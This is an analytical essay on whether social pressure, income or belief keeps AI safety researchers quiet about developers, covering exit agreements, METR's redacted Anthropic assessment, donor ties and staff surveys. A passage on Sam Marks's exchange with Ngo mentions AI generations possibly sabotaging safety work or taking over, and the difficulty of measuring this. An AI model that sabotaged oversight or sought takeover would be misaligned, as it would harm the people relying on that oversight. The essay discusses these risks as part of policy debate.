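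In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo had left that spring and refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision on shares. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise and said it would not take anyone's vested shares.

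Two months later Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked some people to sign such agreements. One of Anthropic's founders confirmed that some existed and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

A contract that puts most of a family's wealth at risk deters criticism far more strongly than any forum norm. Such a contract, rather than approval or timidity, is the most likely explanation for some of the silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024. OpenAI's lawyers had written the rule to protect the company's reputation, but it collapsed within days of becoming public because OpenAI needed its current staff and future recruits to think well of it.

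Developers also decide what their researchers may publish. Someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 described, under *What just happened?*, how their team checked everything that staff wanted to say in public. The team did this to protect secrets and avoid embarrassment, and it refused or edited anything that might cause controversy. It aimed for good publicity or none. It guided researchers who were asked about extinction to answer that such alarmism came from science fiction, that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and that the benefits for health and climate were more interesting. Changing this took months of lobbying inside the company.

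The former employee blamed the resistance on middle managers who didn't know enough about AI to see that AGI might come soon, rather than on senior leadership. The habit was strong enough that, years later, the writer still declined to say more about how DeepMind's staff regarded other laboratories. This case is hard to attribute to either money or reputation alone. A company protects its reputation partly because it is worth money, and the people protecting it here seem to have been afraid of looking silly, much like the academics who thought extinction was a fringe subject.

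Safety staff also depend on their employer for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Later, when the team no longer existed, OpenAI said the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. A critic who compared the two statements called this "gaslighting". The team's leaders could not have enforced the promise, however highly their colleagues thought of them.

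*Several promising software engineers have asked me* goes further, claiming that the vast majority of developers' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling". This claim judges the work by its effects, and a researcher could still do such work sincerely.

### Donors and elections

People outside the companies may still depend on money from them. Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's main donors, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former head, is married to Anthropic's president and now works there. Grant-makers who own part of a developer, or socialize with its managers, are poorly placed to decide whether the world would be better without it, though these ties don't show that any grant-maker has ever turned down a critic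 to protect an investment.

The sums are about to grow, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. One per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, more than 70 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to groups preparing for transformative AI since January 2024. A commenter on Ngo's essay asked who would get the money if Anthropic's people gave away $5 billion in a year, and expected it to go to those who "wine and dine them" or who already had status. New graduates would then follow the jobs, and anyone who complained would look like a sore loser. This prediction could come true without a conspiracy, because applicants only have to guess what a donor would like to hear.

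Developers and their investors also spend money on politics, though not all on the same side. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill on AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stricter rules.

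A politician who sponsors a binding bill can attract a well-funded opponent, unlike one who only signs ControlAI's statement. Someone who looked only at what lawmakers were willing to say would miss this pressure.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR, which evaluates AI developers' systems, is funded by donations but relies on those developers for access to their models and free use of them. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment.

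METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The terms of the work allowed Anthropic to remove any information that was not already public, and allowed METR to tell readers that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR published its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

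Someone who fears a race to superintelligence and someone who wants to win it would both want to keep such information from competitors. The explanation therefore doesn't show an outsider which motive was stronger, even if it is honest. Redaction on this scale was also not routine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing further that was important to its conclusions.

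An earlier difference between public and private wording is easier to judge. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what METR read in private. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

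METR's dependence on access has not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR access again three months later. But the dependence does let Anthropic decide which evidence the public can use to check METR's verdict. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the redactions and thought a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Neither he nor readers who find that absurd can check it against the redacted evidence.

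### When incentives change what people believe

In Kuran's formula, a person has a private view and decides how far to depart from it in public. Jan Kulveit, the head of the research group in Prague, thinks that incentives usually change the private view as well. As he describes it, hardly anyone decides to help kill everybody for money. Instead, money, status and power gradually change what people find plausible, until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful. He calls this an "epistemic distortion field" and doubts that intelligence protects against it, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. The distortion then spreads, since colleagues treat one another's beliefs as evidence.

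In this account, people say what they believe. An employee with a distorted belief would repeat it in an anonymous survey or to a close friend, so telling people to be braver would have no effect.

Kulveit also argues that people who resist the pull get almost nothing for it. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were held back by having nowhere to work things out, as people do with pen and paper, and how to make them better at acting on their own. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing and went back to theoretical work. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money.

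He applied the same reasoning to Kokotajlo, whom Ngo had praised for integrity. People listened to Kokotajlo's warnings partly because he had worked at OpenAI. An even more principled Kokotajlo, who foresaw the problem and never joined, would have struggled to get noticed, so the community finds its examples of good character among people who first took the job.

The researcher who could have multiplied his income by ten thought this analysis was true but lacked a sense of the stakes. The choice was easy for him because he wanted not to die much more than he wanted a few million dollars. Kulveit believed him, but guessed that he himself knew only tens of people who could keep that up sensibly. He said others manage it by letting fear of doom override everything else they want, which he thought was unhealthy and bad for their research. Another commenter pointed out that not working for an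 AI developer must be sustainable, because almost nobody on Earth works for one.

Kulveit's account of his own group is believable, though nobody can check how good its unpublished ideas were. He also reported that its funding had improved in 2026 and that it was growing reasonably fast, so its restraint did not ruin it. The general theory is harder to test because it can explain any convenient belief held by a well-paid person. It applies equally to people outside the companies, who may find it comforting to think that working there is immoral. A belief may also be true even if someone adopted it because it paid well.

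Money also produces status, so it is difficult to say which matters more. A commenter on Ngo's essay searched YouTube for Ngo and found a great many talks and interviews. He then searched for Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who had stayed away from developers, and found only a couple of presentations, though he considered Garrabrant more intelligent than the former employees he had met. Habryka objected that in his own circle a job at a developer badly damages a person's reputation, and that he would much rather invite Garrabrant to an event. Someone else suggested that both were right about their own circles, and that in the larger and more professional one, people naturally look up to developers' staff because they "seem to be the experts and have lots of money".

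### Mistakes that came before the money

Dai's main example in his disagreement with Ngo is hard to explain by commercial incentives, because it concerns an organisation that had very little money. Around 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) planned to build a self-improving AI with good aims before anyone else built a dangerous one, using a small team that might include just one philosopher. Dai considers this plan a very serious strategic error, and nobody was paying MIRI to pursue it. He argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding an attempt at this plan.

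Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai answered that he could find no clear retraction until much later, and that a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by then MIRI was giving up the idea of an AI that would look after humanity's interests in general, and wanted a more limited system that could carry out one decisive task. A third participant was sceptical, because Yudkowsky has said in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015", apparently meaning that he had lost hope by then. There is good evidence for the early plan, but the evidence that MIRI still had it in 2016 is mostly one person's second-hand recollection.

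Ngo's better reply was that MIRI's plan could fail safely, because its first step was to solve theoretical problems about how agents reason, and failing at that would not create anything dangerous. OpenAI's approach was to spend money and computing power on systems that nobody understood.

This exchange supports a mixed explanation. Dai is right that people don't need a salary to reason badly about strategy, and paying everyone less would not have made them wiser. But MIRI's errors mostly had no practical consequences, while similar errors at a company with billions of dollars produced ChatGPT and a race. Dai's habit of doubting everything also had a drawback, since he says it led him to turn down investing in Anthropic when few others did.

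Another participant suggested that making AI more capable may have been much easier than making it safe, so a community that worked on both was bound to get further with capability. Drawing attention to AGI would also inspire some people to build it, either because they doubted the danger or because they thought it safest to build it first. On this account, neither money nor foolishness explains the outcome, and it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

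### A reply from inside Anthropic

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, told Ngo that he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself. If commercial incentives govern belief, Marks's beliefs should show their influence. Yet he accepted that if those choices had made things worse, he should change course rather than argue that this time would be different, and he doubted only that they had made things worse.

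Marks listed ways the situation could be worse. Current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly do not. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks whose results nobody can score automatically, such as investigating another system's behaviour. He thought past safety work deserved some of the credit. Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck.

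They also disagreed about the plan for the future. Marks described it as a chain in which each generation of AI must not take over and must be useful enough, without sabotaging the work, to help people ensure that the next generation meets both conditions. Ngo objected that nobody can reliably measure how close a system is to taking over. A company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed, and a company with a product to sell has a strong incentive to do so.

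Ngo compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when leaders in each country could give reasonable-sounding arguments for arming. Marks answered that some people in the field might be more like medics, or like engineers who improve weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help the army fight. Ngo liked the second comparison and extended it to a group of people who foresee the war and want to prevent it. Some take jobs in weapons departments to make the guns more accurate, and the accurate guns attract enormous investment. By then, he argued, the group can no longer tell its sincere members from those making excuses.

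Marks said that some of his team's work at Anthropic also makes the company's models more valuable, and that to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or fear helping competitors. He said that Anthropic's leaders had generally been reasonable when safety staff asked for things, but added that if they had tricked him, they would probably trick other people too. He expected employees to lose influence as AI took over more of the research. He thought that speeding up a favourite developer was very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and recommended jobs at METR and similar organisations, or on a developer's safety team. He also warned job-seekers that a developer's staff might present evidence selectively or mislead them.

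Someone who had simply adopted his employer's interests probably wouldn't give that last piece of advice. But Marks still has the job and defends the work, as we would expect if Kulveit's theory were right, or if the work were worth doing.

### Working with money and power

One forum writer objected that Ngo blames the influence of money and power but then proposes new community norms, which the writer considered a weak remedy. The writer would instead divide the field into three parts. An intellectual part would keep its high standards, while a political part and a financial part would promote its conclusions to lawmakers and investors. The writer argued that insurers and markets already put a price on hazards, that governments want to avoid instability, and that people from the nuclear industry or epidemiology know how to argue about disasters that have not happened yet. The writer admitted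 that companies do capture regulators, but said that even a flawed regulator has more effect than a polite blog post.

The plan has the advantage of not relying on self-sacrifice. Kulveit, too, would rather change the incentives than ask people to sacrifice themselves. The plan's weakness is that safety researchers have tried something similar before. Many of those who joined OpenAI and Anthropic also meant to influence money and power from close by, and the writer doesn't explain how the new political and financial parts would avoid being influenced by money and power in turn.

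A reader of Ngo's essay defended the insiders more directly, arguing that somebody was going to build AI, so it was better that the builders worried about extinction. If everyone with that worry had stayed away, the reader added, campaigners would now have no alarming quotations from company heads to show to senators. Ngo replied that the difficulty was telling which builders let the worry affect their decisions. He thought the community had been far too ready to accept the words "I care about x-risk" (existential risk) as proof.

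### Warnings as honesty and as marketing

The leaders of three developers signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, as Brinsa notes. If commercial interest alone decided what people say, developers should have been the last to mention extinction, just as tobacco companies did not volunteer that cigarettes killed people.

*Who does AI safety regulation protect*, by the investment firm Contrary, dismisses much "AI safety bluster" as an attempt by large companies to protect themselves from competition. This is plausible, because a safety rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but might force a start-up to close. Warning that AI could threaten the world also advertises the product, because it implies that the product is very powerful. But Contrary backs start-ups,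 so it has its own reasons to dislike such rules. Its explanation also fits large AI companies better than it fits Hinton, who had left Google, or Bengio, who worked at a university.

A company's sacrifices are more informative than its announcements. One critic predicted that a developer would support regulation, and even talk of pausing, as long as this required little sacrifice, and would find a responsible-sounding reason to back out once it required a large one. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause fits the prediction. The company argued that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful competitors.

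In the same month, however, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government responded to the refusal by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* uses the dispute to show that cautious developers may turn down very profitable work and so lose revenue and investment. Ngo, who disapproves of the company's strategy, counts its stand against the administration among the few clear examples of people in the field resisting power.

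The refusal shows that commercial interest does not determine everything Anthropic does. It is weaker evidence of how developers would act on extinction risk, because the company gave up one customer's business but kept building, and nobody has yet seen a leading developer give up its place in the race.

### Whistleblowers, journals and independent money

A contributor to *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a forum discussion of safety jobs at developers, remarked that when engineers in other industries notice malpractice, one of them sometimes has the courage to find a lawyer and become a whistleblower. In June 2024, after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers to make this easier. It called on them to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous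 way to reach directors and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail.

California has since written part of this into law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars large developers from punishing employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers only some staff and does not protect posts on a forum.

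Such protection helps people who know something alarming and fear losing their jobs over it. It would have suited the OpenAI staff who signed away their right to speak. It does little for someone who worries about future shares, a reference or a career in a small industry, since it is hard to prove in court that a company would otherwise have promoted them. It also doesn't address the distortion Kulveit describes, in which people come to think everything is fine and so see nothing to report.

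Habryka would like the field to have something closer to journals, formal membership or courts, so that people could deliberate about its conclusions instead of absorbing them from whoever has the most prestige. He also wonders whether having no such field would have been better. Researchers in several older disciplines might then have thought about AI separately and perhaps less well, but one industry would have found it harder to influence all of them. One reader objected that a divided group is usually easier to take over, citing the conquistadors, who exploited conflicts among the peoples of the Americas. Habryka answered that a loose movement held together by prestige was worse than either alternative.

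An independent journal could refuse to let a company's communications staff edit a paper, and could disclose which passages the company had removed, as METR does. But a journal can publish only what authors send it, so the same evidence would have been missing if METR had submitted its assessment of Anthropic to one.

Independent funding looks more promising. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is enough to hire researchers who might otherwise have gone to a developer, although it can't match what a developer's shares might be worth. If Anthropic's newly rich staff become the main donors to the organisations that check Anthropic, those organisations will still depend on its share price, even though the company doesn't fund them directly. Donors could reduce this problem by selling their shares first, or by committing money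 for many years and letting people with no stake in the company choose the grants.

Marks suggested addressing access as well as money by requiring developers to set aside substantial computing power for research that everyone can read. This would be costly for the companies, and they would surely argue about which results were too dangerous to release. But researchers would no longer have to persuade the sales side of the business before sharing their findings outside the company.

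## What evidence could separate social pressure from money and belief

A researcher who never criticises the AI developer they work for may fear colleagues' disapproval, want to protect the value of their shares, or think the company is doing well. These reasons look alike from outside, but they should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

| | If people fear disapproval | If people fear losing income | If people say what they believe |
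|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI made many people rich | Already quiet | More outspoken | Quiet if unconvinced |
| With no stake in a developer | Quiet where their own colleagues disapprove | More outspoken than staff | Differ from staff only if their beliefs differ |
| Speaking anonymously | More critical | More critical | About as critical |
| After leaving | Franker if they also change friends | Franker once their shares are safe | Unchanged, unless they change their minds |
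| Guessing what colleagues think | Often wrong | Often wrong | Mostly right |

Anonymous answers and wrong guesses about other people's opinions can show that people are hiding their views, but not whether they fear for their standing or their income. The table also leaves out people who stay quiet because they think speaking would do harm. They too would be franker in private, so a gap between public and private opinion isn't always a sign of fear.

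### Before there was much money to lose

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace first surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016 and repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016 she asked about a world in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Researchers rarely mentioned such numbers in public at the time, and few had a fortune at stake, which suggests that embarrassment kept them quiet more than money did. But someone who had never thought about the question might also have answered 5% to avoid ruling anything out, without hiding a view.

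*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and a strong majority wanted the field to prioritise safety research. Some of them may have taken "safety research" to mean work such as making self-driving cars brake in time.

The silence about OpenAI is better evidence, because it also began early. When Hoffman described it in 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares for anyone to lose. Money may still have influenced people, since the field's main funder was backing OpenAI and some of those who stayed silent probably hoped for grants.

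Evidence from later years is less useful for separating these causes, because developers' staff gained a larger financial stake just as talking about extinction became more respectable. Between 2022 and 2026 they had more and more money to lose, yet more of them talked about extinction. Ridicule faded over the same years, which gave staff less to fear from colleagues, and AI systems became far more capable, which gave them more reason to worry.

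### Are people without a stake any franker?

Staff at leading AI developers seem to discuss the automation of AI research more freely than academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about the subject in August and September 2025. Seven worked for leading developers, four had left them and nine were at universities. The current staff said they discussed such scenarios regularly at work and the company encouraged it. A doctoral student said that academics who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at one of the developers thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, though that researcher was describing somebody else's workplace.

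This seems to count against the view that money keeps people quiet, but a company that sells AI can profit from the idea that its AI will soon improve itself, as some sceptical interviewees said. Discussing a danger with one's manager is also much safer than telling a newspaper that the manager is making it worse. Several people at developers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for companies. If so, people at universities and people at companies may differ mainly in what they believe.

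Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. One person devised the categories for the answers, and Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, helped sort people into them.

A much larger survey found only small differences between researchers at companies and those at universities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, out of 99,516 people invited because they had posted AI papers online. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, while the analysed responses came from about 4% of those invited.

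In a confidential questionnaire, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said that AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's texts and images, a rule that would cost the companies a lot of money. Industry researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI and to name hype as their own greatest worry (7% against 4%), and almost none of them named damage to the environment. If salaries strongly shaped private opinion, the gap on training data ought to be wider. However, "industry" here covers any firm that employs AI researchers, and confidential answers can't show what those researchers would say in public.

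Only 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, a result O'Donovan and colleagues call a corrective to the safety community's priorities. But their question allowed only one answer, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation at the next election. The result therefore doesn't contradict the greater worry reported in Grace's 2023 survey.

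### Named, anonymous and former staff

The Hill reported that six of the 13 people who signed the June 2024 letter asking AI developers to protect staff who raise concerns did so anonymously. The six included all four current OpenAI employees but only two of the seven former ones. Fear of their employer would produce this pattern, but the numbers are tiny. Neel Nanda, then working at Google DeepMind, signed by name. He has also said publicly that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. So some staff can talk about extinction under their own names, though accusing their own company may be harder.

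The July 2026 petition for a way to pace AI development had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories on 28 July, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 1,200 soon afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, so it wasn't a criticism of employers. Those who stayed anonymous may have feared abuse from strangers, a future employer or the government, or they may just dislike seeing their names in lists. A study that treated every anonymous signature as a sign of fear of the current employer would misclassify them.

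Mowshowitz also quotes rough signing rates of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, and the DeepMind rate appears to be signatories from all of Google divided by DeepMind's staff alone, which would make it too high. Anthropic's staff may be more worried than staff at the other two. They had also seen their chief executive sign, so signing was safe for them and perhaps even good for their standing.

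A joint letter shows the least that its signatories were willing to say. Mowshowitz thinks this one went about as far as it could without losing important names, while Soares complained that it was "softpedaling". Jacob Coxon is on the July list as an Anthropic employee, six weeks before resigning, so we can compare one person's language before and after leaving. It certainly became harsher, but Coxon chose the words only the second time and may have become more worried in between. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, adds that colleagues who stayed supported Coxon publicly, and that such support was new.

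Insiders with complaints usually seem to prefer anonymity. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has documented six cases in which people at AI companies raised concerns under their own names and 16 in which they did so anonymously. These counts include only reported cases, so they don't show how many people had a concern and told no one. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report whose co-author found the level of concern among staff "difficult to overstate". That remark is also evidence of private worry, but it doesn't show how many people shared it.

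*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll that asked about motives. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% gave fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% gave fear of losing shares. These similar figures don't show that status and money matter about equally, because blacklisting damages people's reputation and also costs them income. The poll came from a marketing agency, and it covered concerns about the accuracy and abilities of products as well as safety, so the 82% can include people whose concern had nothing to do with safety.

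### Guessing what the others think

In early 2024 a company that does alignment research posted two questionnaires on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, one for alignment researchers and one for other effective altruists. About 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists answered, and the company donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements, then guessed how the community as a whole would rate them. AI has changed so much since then that the answers are now mainly of historical interest, but few surveys have measured both actual and perceived opinion in this community.

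The effective altruists overestimated one another's concern about AI. They expected the community to rate AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 as a promising cause, but the average rating was 3.84. They also expected more than 40% to agree that the movement should focus mainly on the long-term future, but about a quarter did. Those who privately preferred malaria nets probably underestimated how many others shared their preference.

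Grants at the time matched respondents' guesses about others' opinions better than they matched respondents' own opinions, so respondents may have inferred what everyone thought from what the big funders paid for. If so, money helped create a false impression of consensus without anyone being afraid to disagree. A researcher with data from larger surveys objected that the most involved effective altruists do care more about the long-term future than less involved ones. Respondents may have been describing the people they heard from most, as the students at Vassar did.

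The surveyed alignment researchers were good at guessing which kinds of research their colleagues favoured, but worse at guessing their outlook on AI. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They were also more optimistic about making progress on alignment in time than they believed others to be. These are the conditions for pluralistic ignorance, but nobody asked respondents whether they had ever hidden a view.

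One reader doubted that busy senior researchers would fill in a form from a little-known company, and guessed that the respondents were mostly junior. The company answered that about 80% of the researchers had funding and 18% helped lead an organisation. We can't tell from either figure how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

Most newer surveys ask people only for their own opinions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. If most of them believe they are in the minority, publishing that figure could change how they behave, much as the Princeton discussions about drinking did. To learn whether they believe this, a survey would have to ask each of them to guess the result.

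### What safety experts regret

The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, held between March 2023 and February 2024, included a question about the field's mistakes. Of the 17 experts, nine said the field relied too much on abstract theory, and eight said it was too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Three said the community was too close to these companies, partly because safety researchers who worked there had a conflict of interest and contracts that limited what they could say.

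Complaints about the community's habits therefore came up more often than complaints about its employers. That doesn't show which did more damage, because the interviewer counted only what people happened to raise, some interviewees worked for developers, and all of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, although several interviewees criticised it.

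The experts also disagreed about whether the field had been too timid. Four thought some of its public voices were too extreme or strange, but Krueger thought people were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Ajeya Cotra thought some researchers had been too secretive about their results because they worried about helping developers or attracting investment. Neither disapproval nor money explains silence that comes from a fear of doing harm.

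How much speakers justify their views may also be evidence of social pressure. In their analysis of podcast interviews, Truong and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on 5.85 premises on average, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. They suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length. The gap is small, though, and an argument that AI will lead to catastrophe may just need more steps.

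### Funding and published conclusions

Money could affect research without silencing anyone, by changing which questions people study. Research on social media offers some evidence of this. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the studies in top journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those studies did not disclose them. Researchers with such ties tended not to study the effects of platform-wide features. An AI researcher who studies how to make a chatbot more polite, but not whether anyone should build its successor, could sincerely be following the same pattern.

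In AI, researchers have mostly counted ties to industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three papers on how computers process language, and took no position on whether this did any harm. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that other researchers cite industry-funded papers more, and that these papers increasingly cite one another. This might reflect industry influence, or the best-equipped laboratories might do the most useful work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that an article about AI policy did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta.

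None of these studies compares what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the dangers of AI. Research on tobacco shows how to make such a comparison. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 37% judged it harmless, and that people with ties to the tobacco industry had written about three-quarters of those. For AI, researchers could collect papers that test the same safety method and check whether developers' staff report better results than outsiders. Any difference would be harder to interpret, because staff can test models that outsiders can't, and might get different results for that reason alone.

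Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought effective altruist money might have influenced how Grace's survey framed its questions about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that an organisation concerned with existential risk ran the survey. Neither objection shows that the figures are wrong, and Grace's defence of her method is more useful for checking them than her list of donors.

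### An invented comparison of staff and outsiders

A hypothetical study could compare how many people criticise a developer under their own names with how many of the same people do so anonymously.

| | Under their own names | Anonymously | Lost when named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Outsiders | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Having to give their names silences 30 in every 100 staff but only 10 in every 100 outsiders. If ordinary awkwardness explains the silence among outsiders and affects staff equally, the remaining 20 points are connected to working for a developer.

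The calculation counts only people who hold a critical view and hide it. Suppose that 60% of the staff were critical of developers when they applied, because many wanted to prevent a disaster from inside, and that a few years of good pay and friendly colleagues changed the minds of a third of these critics. The anonymous figure would then be 40%, as in the table. The calculation would miss this 20-point change in belief, even though it would be as large as the effect of employment on speech. Kulveit describes this kind of influence.

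Selection could also make an AI developer's staff look less critical without anyone having changed their mind. Critics might never apply or might turn the jobs down, or the developer might screen them out at the interview. To detect either kind of selection, a study needs to measure what people thought before they applied and what those who never joined think now.

The 20 points also reflect more than money. An employee who criticises the company may lose a salary, but also the respect of a team, invitations to speak and early access to the best models. Developers supply all of these, and someone they dismiss loses them at the same time. The outsiders' 10 points also mix motives, since some outsiders hope to work for a developer or get a grant from its newly rich staff. Status and money separate only in unusual cases, such as an employee who has already sold enough shares to retire but still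 wants to be included socially.

### People who write on forums

Much of the testimony about pressure in the safety community comes from forums, and people who post there care more than most about what happens there. A writer who loses votes for an unpopular opinion may post about it, while an engineer who has never opened LessWrong and keeps quiet on a lawyer's advice leaves no trace on the site. Forum evidence therefore probably overstates the importance of votes and tone in the field as a whole and understates that of contracts and salaries.

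It also misses the people social pressure affected most, because they stopped writing or never started. The graduate student who gave six reasons for not answering Yudkowsky did so only because Yudkowsky asked.

Recruiting on forums also biases who responds. One recent appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum explained the theory that junior staff at safety organisations filter their opinions to suit senior colleagues, then asked such staff to complete a survey about whether they do. People who recognise themselves in the theory are more likely to answer, so even an overwhelming result would be weak evidence about the staff who did not. Inviting a random sample from staff lists would be better, if the organisations agreed to provide them.

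### Two studies worth doing

A **list experiment** estimates how many people in a group hold a view without revealing which of them hold it. Researchers would split developers' staff into two groups at random. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I studied physics" and "I have moved house this year", and reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with those four and a fifth, "My employer is taking unacceptable risks with other people's lives". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of staff agree with the fifth statement.

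The researchers would then ask other randomly chosen staff the same question directly, some anonymously and some for publication under their names. If 30% agree in the list experiment but only 12% on an ordinary anonymous form, many staff don't trust the form. Repeating everything with outsiders would make the comparison in the table more reliable. The researchers could also ask each person to guess how many colleagues agree.

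The main difficulty is getting a precise estimate. With 500 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Halving that would take 4,000 people in total, and Anthropic has about 5,600 staff on LinkedIn. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies and plans to check that respondents are genuine, partly by asking questions that only an insider could answer. It also plans to monitor how people complete the survey, which may deter the employees who have most to hide.

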